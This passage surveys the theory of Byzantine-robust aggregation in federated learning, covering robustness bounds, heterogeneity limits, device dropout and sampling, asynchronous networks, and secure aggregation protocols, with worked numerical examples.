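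Allouah and colleagues turned this into a general measure. They call a rule $F$ $(f,\kappa)$-robust if, for every set $S$ of $n-f$ updates that could be the honest ones,

$$\lVert F(x_1,\dots,x_n) - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2 \le \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert x_i - \bar{x}_S\rVert^2$$

where $\bar{x}_S$ is the mean of the updates in $S$. In words, the squared error is at most $\kappa$ times the variance of the honest updates. If the honest devices agree exactly, the variance is zero and the rule must return their common value. In the example, the rule must therefore output 0. If the honest mean is really 0.25, the squared error is 0.0625 and the honest variance is 0.1875, so $\kappa$ is at least 1/3. The same calculation for any $n$ and $f$ gives

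$$\kappa \ge \frac{f}{n-2f}$$

For 100 updates, the minimum is 0.01 with one Byzantine device, 0.125 with ten and 12 with 48.

Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, defined the exact worst-case value of $\kappa$ for a rule and showed that some published bounds were looser than researchers had believed. They also gave the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, nine years after its invention. The table gives the best $\kappa$ that their formulas and the other proofs guarantee for 100 updates, ten of them Byzantine.

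| Rule | Largest $f$ that the proof allows | Proven upper limit on $\kappa$ | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | Below $n/2$ | 0.84 | Allouah and colleagues |
| Centred clipping, ideal distance | Below $n/2$ | 1.0 | Wang and colleagues |
| Multi-Krum, averaging 90 updates | Below $n/2$ | 2.6 | Bareilles and colleagues |
| Coordinate-wise median | Below $n/2$ | 5.1 | Allouah and colleagues |
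| Krum, modified version | Below $n/2$ | 6.6 | Bareilles and colleagues |

These numbers are upper limits, so a rule may do better than its number. But the trimmed mean's advantage over Krum is real, because Bareilles and colleagues also proved that Krum's $\kappa$ is at least 1.2. The median has a similar weakness. If 45 honest devices report −1, and 45 honest devices and ten faulty ones report +1, the honest mean is 0 and the trimmed mean is 0.125, but the median is +1. When the honest devices split into two groups, a few wrong updates can decide which group's value the median takes. The trimmed mean is the best of the five rules on this measure of worst-case error, but the comparison doesn't cover how the rules perform on real data.

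An error in each round becomes an error in the finished model. To express this, researchers measure heterogeneity by a number $G$, such that the variance of the honest devices' gradients never exceeds $G^2$. In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues proved that after $T$ rounds with a $\kappa$-robust rule, the server can find a model $\hat\theta$ that satisfies

$$\lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}_H(\hat\theta) \rVert^2 \le 4\kappa G^2 + \frac{4L\,(\mathcal{L}_H(\theta_0)-\mathcal{L}^*)}{T}$$

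The left-hand side measures how far the model is from a point where the honest devices' average loss, $\mathcal{L}_H$, stops improving. $L$ limits how quickly the gradient can change, $\theta_0$ is the starting model and $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the lowest possible loss. More rounds shrink the second term but leave the first unchanged. Any method that works for all such problems has a worst-case error of at least the order of $(f/n)\,G^2$, so no such method can remove the first term entirely.

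The theorem assumes that each device computes one gradient from all its data. It doesn't directly cover federated averaging, in which phones take many steps before reporting, giving their models more time to drift apart.

### A lower breaking point

The measure $G$ is flawed because many problems have no fixed limit on the disagreement. Suppose two devices fit a straight line through the origin, with slope $\theta$. One has the single data point (1, 0) and the other has (0, 1). The gradient is $\theta$ on the first device and 0 on the second, so the variance of the gradients is $\theta^2/4$, which grows without limit as $\theta$ moves away from zero.

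Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, therefore let the disagreement grow with the length of the average honest gradient:

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}_i(\theta) - \nabla \mathcal{L}_H(\theta)\rVert^2 \le G^2 + B^2 \lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}_H(\theta)\rVert^2$$

Here $H$ is the set of honest devices. Under this assumption, no method can guarantee a useful result unless

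$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2}$$

When $B = 0$, this is the familiar one half. When $B = 1$ it falls to one third, and when $B = 2$ to one sixth. Below the breaking point, the error is at least proportional to

$$\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\,G^2$$

When ten of 100 updates are Byzantine, the fraction is 0.125 for $B = 0$, 0.25 for $B = 2$ and 1 for $B = \sqrt{7}$. A designer who plans to tolerate any Byzantine share below half may therefore be far too optimistic if the devices' data differ a lot.

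The proof again uses two situations that the server cannot tell apart. The devices form three groups, and one model fits the first group best while another fits the other two. The Byzantine group is the first in one situation and the last in the other. As $B$ grows, the honest solutions in the two situations can be further apart, and at the breaking point the distance between them can be arbitrarily large. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) uses a related argument, with two learning problems for which a robust rule returns the same result, so any training method fails on at least one.

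*Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) established how the choice of rule affects this error. For a given $\kappa$, the unavoidable error is of order $\kappa G^2/(1-\kappa B^2)$. Earlier work had proved such a lower limit only for $B = 0$. Inserting the smallest possible value, $\kappa = f/(n-2f)$, gives the fraction above. The formula also shows that a rule with a smaller $\kappa$ can tolerate a larger $B^2$. With ten Byzantine updates out of 100, a rule with the smallest possible $\kappa$ could tolerate any $B^2$ below 8. For the trimmed mean, the proven limit on $\kappa$ guarantees this only for $B^2$ below about 1.2.

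### How variation among honest devices hides wrong updates

In all these results, the error grows with the variance of the honest updates. A server can confidently reject an update only if no honest device would plausibly have sent it. If the four honest phones report 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0, a faulty phone's update of −1 stands out and the median remains 1.0. If they report −1, 0, 2 and 3, their mean is still 1.0, but the faulty −1 looks normal and lowers the median to 0. Xiang and colleagues note that when all the honest devices agree, any deviation by a Byzantine device stands out.

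Honest updates vary because of sampling noise and because devices hold different kinds of data, and operators can do much more about the noise. Each phone computes its update from a limited sample, so a phone that uses 25 examples has about twice as much noise in its gradient as one that uses 100. Larger batches reduce this noise, as does averaging a device's gradients over several rounds. Data heterogeneity remains however many examples each phone uses, because phones in Australia, for example, will still have more pictures of kangaroos. In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah and colleagues explain that when all the data come from one source, methods for reducing noise close the gap that Byzantine devices exploit, but these methods help little when the sources differ.

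*Fixing by Mixing* introduced nearest-neighbour mixing, which can reduce the apparent differences. Before applying a robust rule, the server replaces each update with the average of the $n-f$ updates closest to it, including itself. This reduces the variance of the honest updates to at most $8f/(n-f)$ times its original value. With two Byzantine updates out of 100, the variance falls by at least 84%. With ten, the proven reduction is only 11%, and because mixing can also shift the honest mean, the overall guarantee for the median does not improve. A formula cited by Wang and colleagues guarantees an improvement for the median only up to a Byzantine share of about 9%.

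The guarantee depends on whether devices that are wrong by accident are counted as Byzantine. Suppose that 100 phones report, five under an attacker's control and ten with mislabelled data. Counting all fifteen as Byzantine gives a minimum $\kappa$ of 15/70, or 0.21. Counting the ten as honest phones with unusual data lowers it to 5/90, or 0.06, but their updates then increase the honest variance. They also become part of the honest average, so the model is trained partly on their wrong labels. If their errors are small and random, counting them as honest may still give the better guarantee. A phone that sends enormous numbers is clearly better counted as Byzantine, since a single such update would make the honest variance enormous too.

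### Guarantees about where the result lies

The results so far limit the distance between the server's output and the honest mean. Another approach is to impose a validity condition, which requires the output to lie within a region defined by the honest updates. The traditional choice of region is the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the honest updates with nonnegative weights. This works well for a single number but badly for a large model, because it requires $f < n/(d+1)$. To tolerate one Byzantine device while training a million parameters, the server would need more than a million devices.

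*Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (Cambus, Milentijević and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hull with the smallest ball that contains all the honest updates. Requiring the output to lie inside this ball is also too strict. The server doesn't know which $n-f$ updates are honest, so it would need a point inside the ball of every possible group of that size, and in a model with many parameters such a point may not exist. But if the output may lie slightly outside the ball, up to $c$ times its radius from the centre, a solution exists whenever honest devices are in the majority. The paper gives an optimal rule for which $c$ is always below $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41.

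They also proved guarantees for three simpler rules. For 100 updates, ten of them Byzantine, $c$ is at most 1.22 for minimum-diameter averaging, 2.25 for the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates), and 3.5 for the medoid (the reported update with the smallest total distance to the others). These limits do not depend on the number of parameters or on how the data are distributed, though some are probably looser than necessary. The optimal rule also takes a lot of computation, since the server must compute a ball for every possible group of honest devices, which means the same 17 trillion subsets as before.

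A guarantee based on a ball is sensitive to one unusual honest device. Suppose that 89 honest phones send the same update and one sends an update at distance 1 from it. The smallest ball containing these updates has radius 0.5, and even with $c = 1.22$ the output could be as far as 1.10 from the honest mean. The variance of the updates is only about 0.011, so the trimmed mean, with $\kappa = 0.84$, stays within 0.1 of the honest mean. For phones with very diverse owners, the limit based on variance is therefore likely to be more informative, though it doesn't confine the output to any particular region.

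### Progress on heterogeneous data

Even when an update is so extreme that it must be wrong, clipping still lets it pull the average towards itself. Wang and colleagues tested this with 19 points in a plane, ten honest ones scattered around (0, 0) and nine false ones close to (10, 10). Centred clipping drifted away from the honest mean even when it started there. Their alternative, based on what they call a truncated-quadratic loss, leaves out any update beyond a threshold distance from the current estimate, and in the same test it moved towards the honest mean. It tolerates any Byzantine share below one half, and it remains robust if the server always assumes that about half the devices are Byzantine.

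This is an improvement for obvious outliers, but it cannot remove the ambiguity in the example with eight zeros and two ones. When all the outliers pull in the same direction and their share is small enough, the squared error of centred clipping is exactly $f/(n-2f)$ times the honest variance, according to the formula of Wang and colleagues. No rule can guarantee a smaller error in the worst case. Dropping distant updates therefore helps more with accidents such as memory errors than with false updates that resemble honest ones.

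A more promising way around the limit is for the devices to share only part of the model. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (2026), they jointly learn the part that turns raw data into useful features, and each device fits its own final layer, the "head", which turns features into answers. Phones might share a way to recognise fur and ears in a picture, while each makes its own estimate of how likely the animal is to be a kangaroo. Once each device has fitted its head, the honest devices' updates to the shared part differ only by errors that shrink with more rounds and more data. The differences that usually hide false updates therefore shrink during training. This doesn't contradict the lower bound, which applies to a single model for all devices. The method assumes that one set of features suits all the honest devices, which may not be true of a phone with mislabelled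 or badly processed data.

Privacy makes the limit worse. Xiang and colleagues studied user-level differential privacy, which adds random noise so that an observer cannot tell whether any particular person took part. They proved that the error is at least of the order of

$$\frac{f}{n}G^2 + \left(1+\frac{f}{n}\right)\frac{d\,G^2\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2(n-f)^2}$$

where smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean stronger privacy. The first term is the familiar cost of heterogeneity. The second is the cost of privacy, which increases with the size of the model but falls quickly as more honest devices take part. In a round with thousands of phones it may be affordable, but for ten hospitals it could easily dominate. Xiang and colleagues also found an algorithm that matches this bound for strongly convex problems, so there is little left to gain in that setting without changing the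 assumptions.

*Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) relaxes other common conditions but still assumes limited heterogeneity, because no method can be robust if honest devices may differ without limit. An operator who cannot inspect the data on phones cannot check this assumption directly. Cambus and colleagues also assume reliable communication and a known maximum number of Byzantine devices, but when real phones drop out, the Byzantine share can change from one round to the next.

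## Proofs about missing and late devices: how absence weakens the defence

A missing update cannot push the model in a wrong direction, but it leaves fewer honest updates to outweigh the wrong ones. The guarantees of robust aggregation hold only if the Byzantine share of updates stays within a limit, and honest phones that drop out can raise the share past that limit even if an attacker does nothing more.

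### When honest devices drop out

Suppose that a server selects $n$ devices, that $b$ of them are malicious and always report, and that each honest device drops out with probability $d$. On average $(n-b)(1-d)$ honest updates arrive, so the Byzantine share is about

$$\frac{b}{b+(n-b)(1-d)}$$

With $n = 100$ and $b = 20$, the Byzantine share starts at 20%. It rises to 25% when a quarter of the honest devices are missing, and to 29% when 40% are missing. Google and Meta reported dropout rates of up to 10%, at which the share would be at most 22%, so ordinary dropout does little harm by itself.

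Phones can also be absent because of the time of day. Suppose an attacker keeps its phones plugged in and online all day, and they make up 20% of the available phones at the busiest hour. If the number of honest phones then falls to a quarter of its peak, in line with the daily swing Google reported, the attacker controls half of the available phones.

Selecting extra devices, the usual remedy for dropout, can increase the malicious share of the updates. A server that needs 100 updates might select 130 devices and close the round when the first 100 have reported. If 20% of the selected devices are malicious and respond immediately, 26 of the 100 updates are malicious, even if no honest device fails.

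Malicious devices may drop out too. Maric and Abbas (2026), in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, give a more general formula, in which Byzantine devices report with probability $p_B$ and honest ones with probability $p_H$:

$$\frac{b\,p_B}{b\,p_B+(n-b)\,p_H}$$

The share depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. If both groups drop out at the same rate, it stays at 20% on average. If 40% of the honest devices and 20% of the malicious ones are missing, it rises to 25%. Phones that are Byzantine by accident may well drop out more often than healthy ones, since a failing phone is likely to fail in more than one way. In that case the share falls below 20%. Setting $p_B = 1$ in the formula is therefore a reasonable worst case for attackers but too pessimistic for broken phones.

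How soon a defence fails depends on whether the designer set it to tolerate a fraction or a fixed number of Byzantine updates. Suppose the designer expects 20% of updates to be malicious and, to be safe, has the trimmed mean discard 25% of the values at each end. The table shows what happens as honest devices disappear. The last column is for a rule that allows for exactly 20 Byzantine updates. It gives the smallest possible $\kappa$, the factor that relates the squared error to the variance of the honest updates.

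| Honest devices missing | Updates received | Byzantine share | Values that a 25% trim discards at each end | Smallest possible $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 20% | 25 | 0.33 |
| 10% | 92 | 22% | 23 | 0.38 |
| 25% | 80 | 25% | 20 | 0.50 |
| 40% | 68 | 29% | 17 | 0.71 |
| 60% | 52 | 38% | 13 | 1.67 |
| 75% | 40 | 50% | 10 | None |

Once more than a quarter of the honest devices are missing, the 25% trim discards fewer than 20 values at each end, so extreme malicious values can remain. A trim of exactly 20 values at each end keeps working until three quarters of the honest devices are missing, because the number of malicious devices stays the same. But this fixed trim becomes wasteful as honest devices go missing. With 68 updates, it discards 40 values for every parameter, and the error bound is more than twice what it was with 100 updates.

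If the devices hold very different data, even the count may not help. When their disagreement is modelled as growing with the gradient, no rule works above a Byzantine share of $1/(2+B^2)$. For $B^2 = 2$ the limit is 25%, which the attacker in this example reaches when a quarter of the honest devices are missing.

### Unlucky samples

A designer can set a rule for 20 malicious devices only if the selection contains 20. When a server draws a few devices at random from a large population, the number of malicious ones varies from round to round. If 20% of the population is Byzantine and the server draws ten devices, the chance of a Byzantine majority is

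$$\sum_{i=6}^{10}\binom{10}{i}\,0.2^i\,0.8^{10-i} \approx 0.0064$$

or about 0.6%. This sounds tolerable, but training lasts many rounds. The chance of at least one such round in 1,000 is $1-(1-0.0064)^{1000}$, or 99.8%, and the server should expect about six of them. Half is already too many for any robust rule, and at least five of the ten devices are Byzantine in 3.3% of rounds. As *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) points out, a server that uses only the current round's messages cannot reliably tell honest updates from Byzantine ones when the latter are in the majority.

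A Byzantine majority is much rarer in larger samples. With 50 devices, it occurs about once in two million rounds, so the chance of at least one occurring in 1,000 rounds is about 0.05%.

Dropout can undo most of this improvement. Suppose the server draws 50 devices, the malicious ones always report and 40% of the honest ones drop out. Malicious updates then outnumber honest ones in about 0.5% of rounds, so a sample of 50 with heavy dropout is hardly safer than a sample of ten with none. Over 1,000 rounds a Byzantine majority is again almost certain.

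A round can also fail without a Byzantine majority, because rules such as Krum and the trimmed mean need a value for $f$, the number of Byzantine updates to allow for, and the true number can exceed it. In the experiments in *SWB-DM* (2026), the server sets $f$ to the population's Byzantine share times the sample size, because a real server cannot know the true number in any round. For ten devices and a share of 20%, this gives $f = 2$, but three or more devices are Byzantine in 32% of rounds. For 50 devices it gives $f = 10$, and the true number is higher in 42% of rounds. A larger sample therefore protects the server only if the designer also sets $f$ above the average number of Byzantine devices.

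### How many devices to sample

Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, worked out how large the sample and the margin must be. Let $\beta$ be the Byzantine share of the population, $T$ the number of rounds and $\epsilon$ the acceptable risk that any round goes wrong. The server can choose an $f$ below half the sample that is large enough for every round, with probability at least $1-\epsilon$, if it samples at least

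$$\left\lceil \frac{\ln(4T/\epsilon)}{D(1/2,\beta)} \right\rceil + 2$$

devices, where

$$D(\alpha,\beta) = \alpha\ln\frac{\alpha}{\beta} + (1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{1-\beta}$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a sample with a Byzantine share of $\alpha$ departs from a population with a share of $\beta$. For 1,000 rounds and a risk of 1%, the server needs 28 devices if 10% of the population is Byzantine, 60 if 20% is, 150 if 30% is and 634 if 40% is. If the formula gives a number larger than the total number of devices, the server selects all of them.

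The number of rounds matters much less than the Byzantine share. With a 20% Byzantine share, training for 10,000 rounds instead of 1,000 raises the number of devices required from 60 to 71. If 40% of the honest devices drop out, however, the Byzantine share among those reporting rises to 29%, and the server needs 141 updates, so it has to select more than 200 devices.

The formula gives a somewhat larger sample than necessary. Direct calculation shows that sampling 50 devices keeps the risk of a round without an honest majority to about 0.2% over 1,000 rounds. But Allouah and colleagues also proved that shrinking the sample by more than a constant factor raises the chance of such a round above the acceptable risk. In a test with 150 devices, 30 of them Byzantine, they trained a model for 500 rounds to recognise handwritten characters. Training failed when the server sampled fewer than 30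 devices, while the formula gives 57.

Sampling the minimum number of devices gives the server an honest majority, but the error can still be large. With 60 devices, the server has to allow for 29 Byzantine ones, so the smallest possible $\kappa$ is $29/(60-58)$, or 14.5. Allouah and colleagues derived a second threshold, 196 devices in this example. With that many, the server has to allow for only 69 Byzantine devices, and the smallest possible $\kappa$ falls to 1.2. Sampling 1,000 devices would lower it to about 0.55, so five times as many devices would only halve the error. Ordinary federated averaging has no such threshold, because without Byzantine devices a larger sample keeps reducing the leading error term.

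Their theorem also covers devices that take several training steps before they report, as real phones do. If the steps are small enough, the remaining error is of order

$$\frac{\hat f}{\hat n}\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{K}+G^2\right)$$

where $\hat n$ is the sample size, $\hat f$ the number of Byzantine devices that the rule allows for, $K$ the number of steps, $\sigma^2$ the noise in each gradient and $G^2$ the limit on heterogeneity. More steps reduce the noise that Byzantine devices can hide behind. This is useful for phones, which take part too rarely to average their gradients over several rounds.

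### Limiting the harm of a bad round

A server can also accept that bad rounds will happen and limit what each one can do. Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once*, do this by having devices report changes in their gradients. The server keeps a running estimate $g_k$ of the average gradient, and most rounds proceed as follows:

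1. The server moves the model from $x_k$ to $x_{k+1} = x_k - \gamma g_k$, where $\gamma$ is the step size.
2. Each sampled device estimates how much its gradient differs between the two models and sends the difference.
3. The server shortens any difference that is longer than $\lambda = \alpha\lVert x_{k+1}-x_k\rVert$.
4. It combines the differences with a robust rule and adds the result to $g_k$.

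The limit $\lambda$ depends on how far the model has just moved. In a smooth problem, a gradient can change by at most some constant $L$ times the length of the move, so the server can estimate how large an honest difference can be. The main theorem of Malinovsky and colleagues sets $\lambda$ to $\alpha$ times the length of the move, with $\alpha = 2L$. Suppose the model has one parameter, the gradient estimate is 1.0, the model has moved by 0.01 and $L = 5$. An honest difference is then at most 0.05 and the limit is 0.1. Even if every sampled device is Byzantine, the new estimate lies between 0.9 and 1.1. Without clipping, those devices could have made it any number. As training converges, the moves become shorter and the limit decreases.

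The harm from a bad round stays in the running estimate, so the server needs to refresh it. With a small probability $r$, the server runs a round in which devices send their full gradients, without clipping. Byzantine devices must be a minority in that round, and to guarantee this the server has to sample more than twice as many devices as there are Byzantine ones in the whole population. That is feasible for 20 hospitals, five of them Byzantine, but with a million phones, 20% of them Byzantine, the server would have to sample more than 400,000 in one round.

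The theorem also requires smaller steps when bad rounds are likely, and the error that remains because of heterogeneity grows in proportion to $1/r$. Allouah and colleagues criticise the $1/r$ factor because $r$ may have to be very small to keep average computation low. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* adds that the method needs large batches or full gradients, which are inefficient for deep learning.

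Malinovsky and colleagues tested the idea with an attack designed for partial participation. Five of 20 devices were Byzantine, all 20 had the same data, and the server sampled four per round. The Byzantine devices behaved honestly unless they formed a majority of the sample. When they did, they all sent a vector pointing back to the starting model. By direct calculation, this happens in only 3.2% of rounds, but without clipping the model stayed stuck near its starting point. With clipping, it converged to the best solution. In further tests with neural networks and handwritten digits, none of the robust rules withstood this attack without clipping. However, the version for neural networks is a heuristic that the convergence proof does not cover.

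### Exposure under intermittent participation

Sampling theorems usually assume that the server chooses how many devices take part. Maric and Abbas studied networks in which it cannot, such as those that rely on satellites, where a device may be out of contact for long periods. They express the condition for a safe round as

$$\frac{f(t)}{n(t)} < \tau$$

where $n(t)$ is the number of devices that report in round $t$, $f(t)$ is the number of these that are Byzantine, and $\tau$ is the share that the aggregation rule tolerates. A round that violates this condition is exposed. Exposure means that the guarantee no longer applies, but the attack may still fail, depending on what the Byzantine devices send and how much the honest updates vary.

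Some rules also need a minimum number of devices. The usual condition for Krum is $n(t) \ge 2f(t)+3$. A round with four devices, one of them Byzantine, fails this condition even though only 25% of the devices are Byzantine. Maric and Abbas call rounds with few devices "thin rounds".

If each of $N$ devices, $f$ of them Byzantine, reports independently with probability $p$, the chance that a round with at least one report is exposed is

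$$P = \frac{1}{1-(1-p)^N}\sum_{i\ge 1,\; i/(i+j)\,\ge\,\tau}\binom{f}{i}\binom{N-f}{j}\,p^{i+j}(1-p)^{N-i-j}$$

The sum covers every combination of $i$ Byzantine and $j$ honest reports in which the Byzantine share is at least $\tau$, and the fraction in front of it adjusts for rounds without any reports. Over $W$ independent rounds, the chance of at least one exposed round is

$$1-(1-P)^W$$

which approaches certainty as training continues, however small $P$ is.

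Maric and Abbas checked the formula for $P$ with 50,000 simulated trials for each participation rate. They used 200 devices, a Byzantine share of 15% and a tolerance of 33%. When each device had a 2% chance of reporting, so that four reported on average, 21% of rounds were exposed. Lower participation does not always increase the risk, because if only one device reports, the chance that it is Byzantine is 15%.

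They then simulated 300 rounds of training in which Byzantine devices reversed the sign of their updates and the server used the coordinate-wise median. With a participation rate of 30%, the squared error fell below 0.001. With a rate of 3%, it levelled off at about 0.01. The paper gives the exposure at the 3% rate as 21%, but its own formula gives about 16%. Even 16% overstates how often the median could fail, because it is based on a threshold of one third, while the median tolerates any Byzantine share below one half. At least half of the reporting devices were Byzantine in only about 5% of rounds.

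Two further simulations compared remedies at the 3% rate. In one, the server ignored every round with fewer than eight reports. The large errors disappeared, but training took nearly all 300 rounds to approach its final accuracy, as expected when the server skips about three quarters of rounds. In the other, the server kept the updates from rounds with too few reports and combined them once it had at least eight. Early training was then about as fast as without protection, and the later errors did not occur.

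Maric and Abbas overstate their result when they conclude that this buffering resolves the conflict between safety and speed. Among eight devices drawn from this population, at least three are Byzantine about 10% of the time, so waiting for eight reports reduces exposure but does not eliminate it. Updates that wait in a buffer were also computed from an older model. The simulations tracked the error of a set of parameters under one simple attack, so they are weak evidence of how a real model would perform.

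The formula for exposure over time also assumes that rounds are independent. Phones in the same time zone and devices under the same satellite tend to appear and disappear together, so exposed rounds may come in clusters. An attacker can exploit this by staying silent in rounds with many reports and reporting in rounds with few. Maric and Abbas suggest, but did not test, adjusting the trim to the number of reports, limiting the weight of devices that take part unusually often, and using satellite timetables to predict which rounds will have few reports.

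### The cost of not knowing who is slow

So far the server has known when a round was over. In an asynchronous network there is no limit on how long a message may take, so a server cannot tell a slow device from a silent one. Suppose that $n$ devices take part and up to $f$ are Byzantine. The server cannot insist on more than $n-f$ replies, because the Byzantine devices may never send theirs. But the $f$ devices it leaves out may all be honest and merely slow, in which case all $f$ Byzantine devices are among those that replied. Only $n-2f$ of the replies are then honest. For an honest majority, $n-2f$ must exceed $f$, so

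$$n > 3f$$

With 100 devices, the server can tolerate 33 Byzantine ones instead of 49. With ten hospitals, it can tolerate three instead of four.

*Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2020) proved that no asynchronous method can do better, even with a trusted server. Suppose there are three groups of $f$ devices, and the server receives 0 from one group, 1 from another and nothing from the third. If the devices that sent 1 are Byzantine and the silent ones are honest and hold 0, the answer should be 0. If instead the devices that sent 0 are Byzantine and the silent ones are honest and hold 1, the answer should be 1. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so it cannot tell which answer is right. If it could rely on receiving a message from every honest device, $2f+1$ devices would be enough.

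Waiting for fewer replies also doubles the unavoidable error when the devices hold different data. When ten devices, two of them Byzantine, sent eight 0s and two 1s, a robust rule had to output 0 although the honest mean could be 0.25. If the server receives only eight of the ten replies, six 0s and two 1s, the rule must still output 0. But two of the 0s may come from Byzantine devices, and the two slow devices may both hold 1. The honest devices would then hold four 0s and four 1s, with a mean of 0.5.

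The dropout formula gives the bound when the number of missing honest devices equals the number of malicious ones. With 20 malicious devices and 20 missing honest ones out of 100, the malicious share is $20/80$, or 25%. A deadline lets the server finish the round, but the server can rely on the easier limit of $2f+1$ only if every honest device meets the deadline. *Asynchronous Byzantine Federated Learning* (2024) describes a method that needs only $2f+1$ devices, but with exactly that number the method behaves like a synchronous one.

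The same limit appears in systems without a server, for a further reason. In *Model-Consistent Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Federated Learning for Collaborative Missions* (Li, Bhujel and colleagues, 2026), the devices agree on a common set of at least $n-f$ updates before each of them combines that set. A Byzantine device could send different updates to different devices, but any two groups of $n-f$ devices share at least $f+1$ members when $n > 3f$. At least one honest device therefore belongs to both groups and can prevent them from accepting conflicting updates. A device whose update is not in the common set loses 20% of its trust score for that round, so an honest device that is late three times in a row keeps only 51% of its score. This penalty is milder than exclusion, but it still shifts weight towards devices that always report, which may include the attacker's.

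### How secure aggregation copes with dropout

Secure aggregation hides each update behind random numbers, called masks, that cancel out when the server adds up all the updates. Suppose three phones hold updates of 2, 3 and 4. Each pair agrees on a mask, which one phone adds and the other subtracts. If the masks are 10 for the first and second phones, 7 for the first and third, and 5 for the second and third, the phones send

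$$2+10+7=19, \qquad 3-10+5=-2, \qquad 4-7-5=-8$$

The server adds these and gets 9, the correct sum, without learning any single update.

If the third phone drops out before it uploads, the other two messages add up to 17 instead of 5, because its masks no longer cancel. To prepare for this, each phone splits the secret from which it generates its masks into shares and gives them to the others. A common method, Shamir's secret sharing, hides the secret in a polynomial of degree $t$, so that any $t+1$ shares reveal it and any $t$ reveal nothing. When the third phone disappears, the other two send the server enough shares to reconstruct its masks, and the server subtracts the excess 12. *Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning* (Zhu, Wan and Caire, 2026) divides such protocols into three phases: distributing the keys, uploading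 the masked updates and eliminating the masks.

Late phones create a different problem. If the third phone's message of −8 arrives after the server has reconstructed that phone's masks, the server can work out that the phone's update was 4. Practical protocols therefore give each phone an extra mask of its own, and the surviving phones help the server remove either that mask or the shared ones, but never both.

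Too much dropout also threatens privacy directly, because if only one device remains, the sum is that device's update. *Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation With Heterogeneous Client Quantization* (2026), which lets devices send numbers with different precision, describes how dropout can leave only one device in part of the calculation, exposing that part of its update. Other devices must also help remove the masks within a set time. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (2026) notes that the original protocol with pairwise masks assumes a synchronous network for this reason.

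In some of these protocols, missing and malicious devices count towards the same limit. In *DISAGG* (Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues, 2026), a small committee of devices adds up the updates. The protocol can tolerate Byzantine members only if corrupt and missing members together make up less than a third of the committee. When calculating the required committee size, the paper assumes that only honest members drop out, the same worst case as in the dropout formula.

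Joo, Hong and Shin (2026), in *TIERSECAGG*, state the exchange rate between the two kinds of failure. In their protocol, each device sends one bit per parameter, a vote to move it up or down, and a local server learns only which side won. The protocol recovers the right result from $n$ devices despite $e$ wrong shares and $s$ missing ones if

$$2e+s \le n-\delta-1$$

where $\delta$ is the degree of the polynomial that hides the result. With 100 devices and a degree of 60, the server can cope with 39 missing shares, or with 19 wrong ones, or with ten wrong and 19 missing. A wrong share costs twice as much as a missing one because the server can see a gap, but has to find a wrong share before it can correct it. The correction works in the same way whether the cause was a memory fault, a firmware bug or an attacker. It does not help against a device that follows the protocol correctly but casts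 a false vote.

### Robust aggregation of hidden updates

That last limitation applies to secure aggregation in general. It protects the sum from missing devices and keeps each device's data private, but it does not check whether the updates make sense. A single Byzantine device can still distort the sum at will, and the server cannot compare individual updates, which the median and Krum require. Joo and colleagues compared the main families of protocols and found that those built for dropout do not resist Byzantine updates, while ordinary robust rules do not keep updates private. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) states that it is unclear whether robust rules are compatible with existing secure aggregation methods, most of which support only addition.

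The most modest solution keeps the sum but limits what can enter it. In *Armadillo* (2025), each device uses a zero-knowledge proof to show the server that its hidden update is no longer than a set limit, without revealing anything else about the update. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026), each device commits to its update and the update's length, so that it cannot change either afterwards. The paper also suggests signatures to prevent one device from submitting several updates. According to *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026), designers keep the statements to be proved simple because the proofs take a lot of computation on the device.

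Such proofs let the server enforce a norm bound without seeing the updates. If the limit is $C$, 20 Byzantine updates among 100 can move the average by at most $0.4C$. If 40% of the honest devices drop out, this maximum rises to $0.59C$, so the protection weakens only gradually. As with ordinary norm bounding, the server still accepts a false update of normal length.

A more ambitious approach runs the robust rule itself on hidden data. *PRoVeFL* (2026) lets several servers apply existing rules to masked and encrypted updates and check the result of each step. Additions, weighted averages and lengths are fairly easy to calculate this way. Sorting and comparing take much more computation, which is a problem for the median and the trimmed mean.

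*GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) finds the median through a series of counts instead of by sorting. The devices, which work without a central server, secretly count how many of them hold a value at or below some number, then use the result to narrow the search. Suppose five devices hold 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and −100, and the search starts between −2 and 2. Only one value is at or below 0, so the median must be higher. Four are at or below 1, so it cannot be above 1. One is at or below 0.5, so the median lies between 0.5 and 1. Nine such counts locate it to within 0.01. Each device contributes only a yes or a no to each count, so −100 has no more effect than any other low value. Small committees do the counting and add noise to each total for privacy. The experiments simulated up to a million devices.

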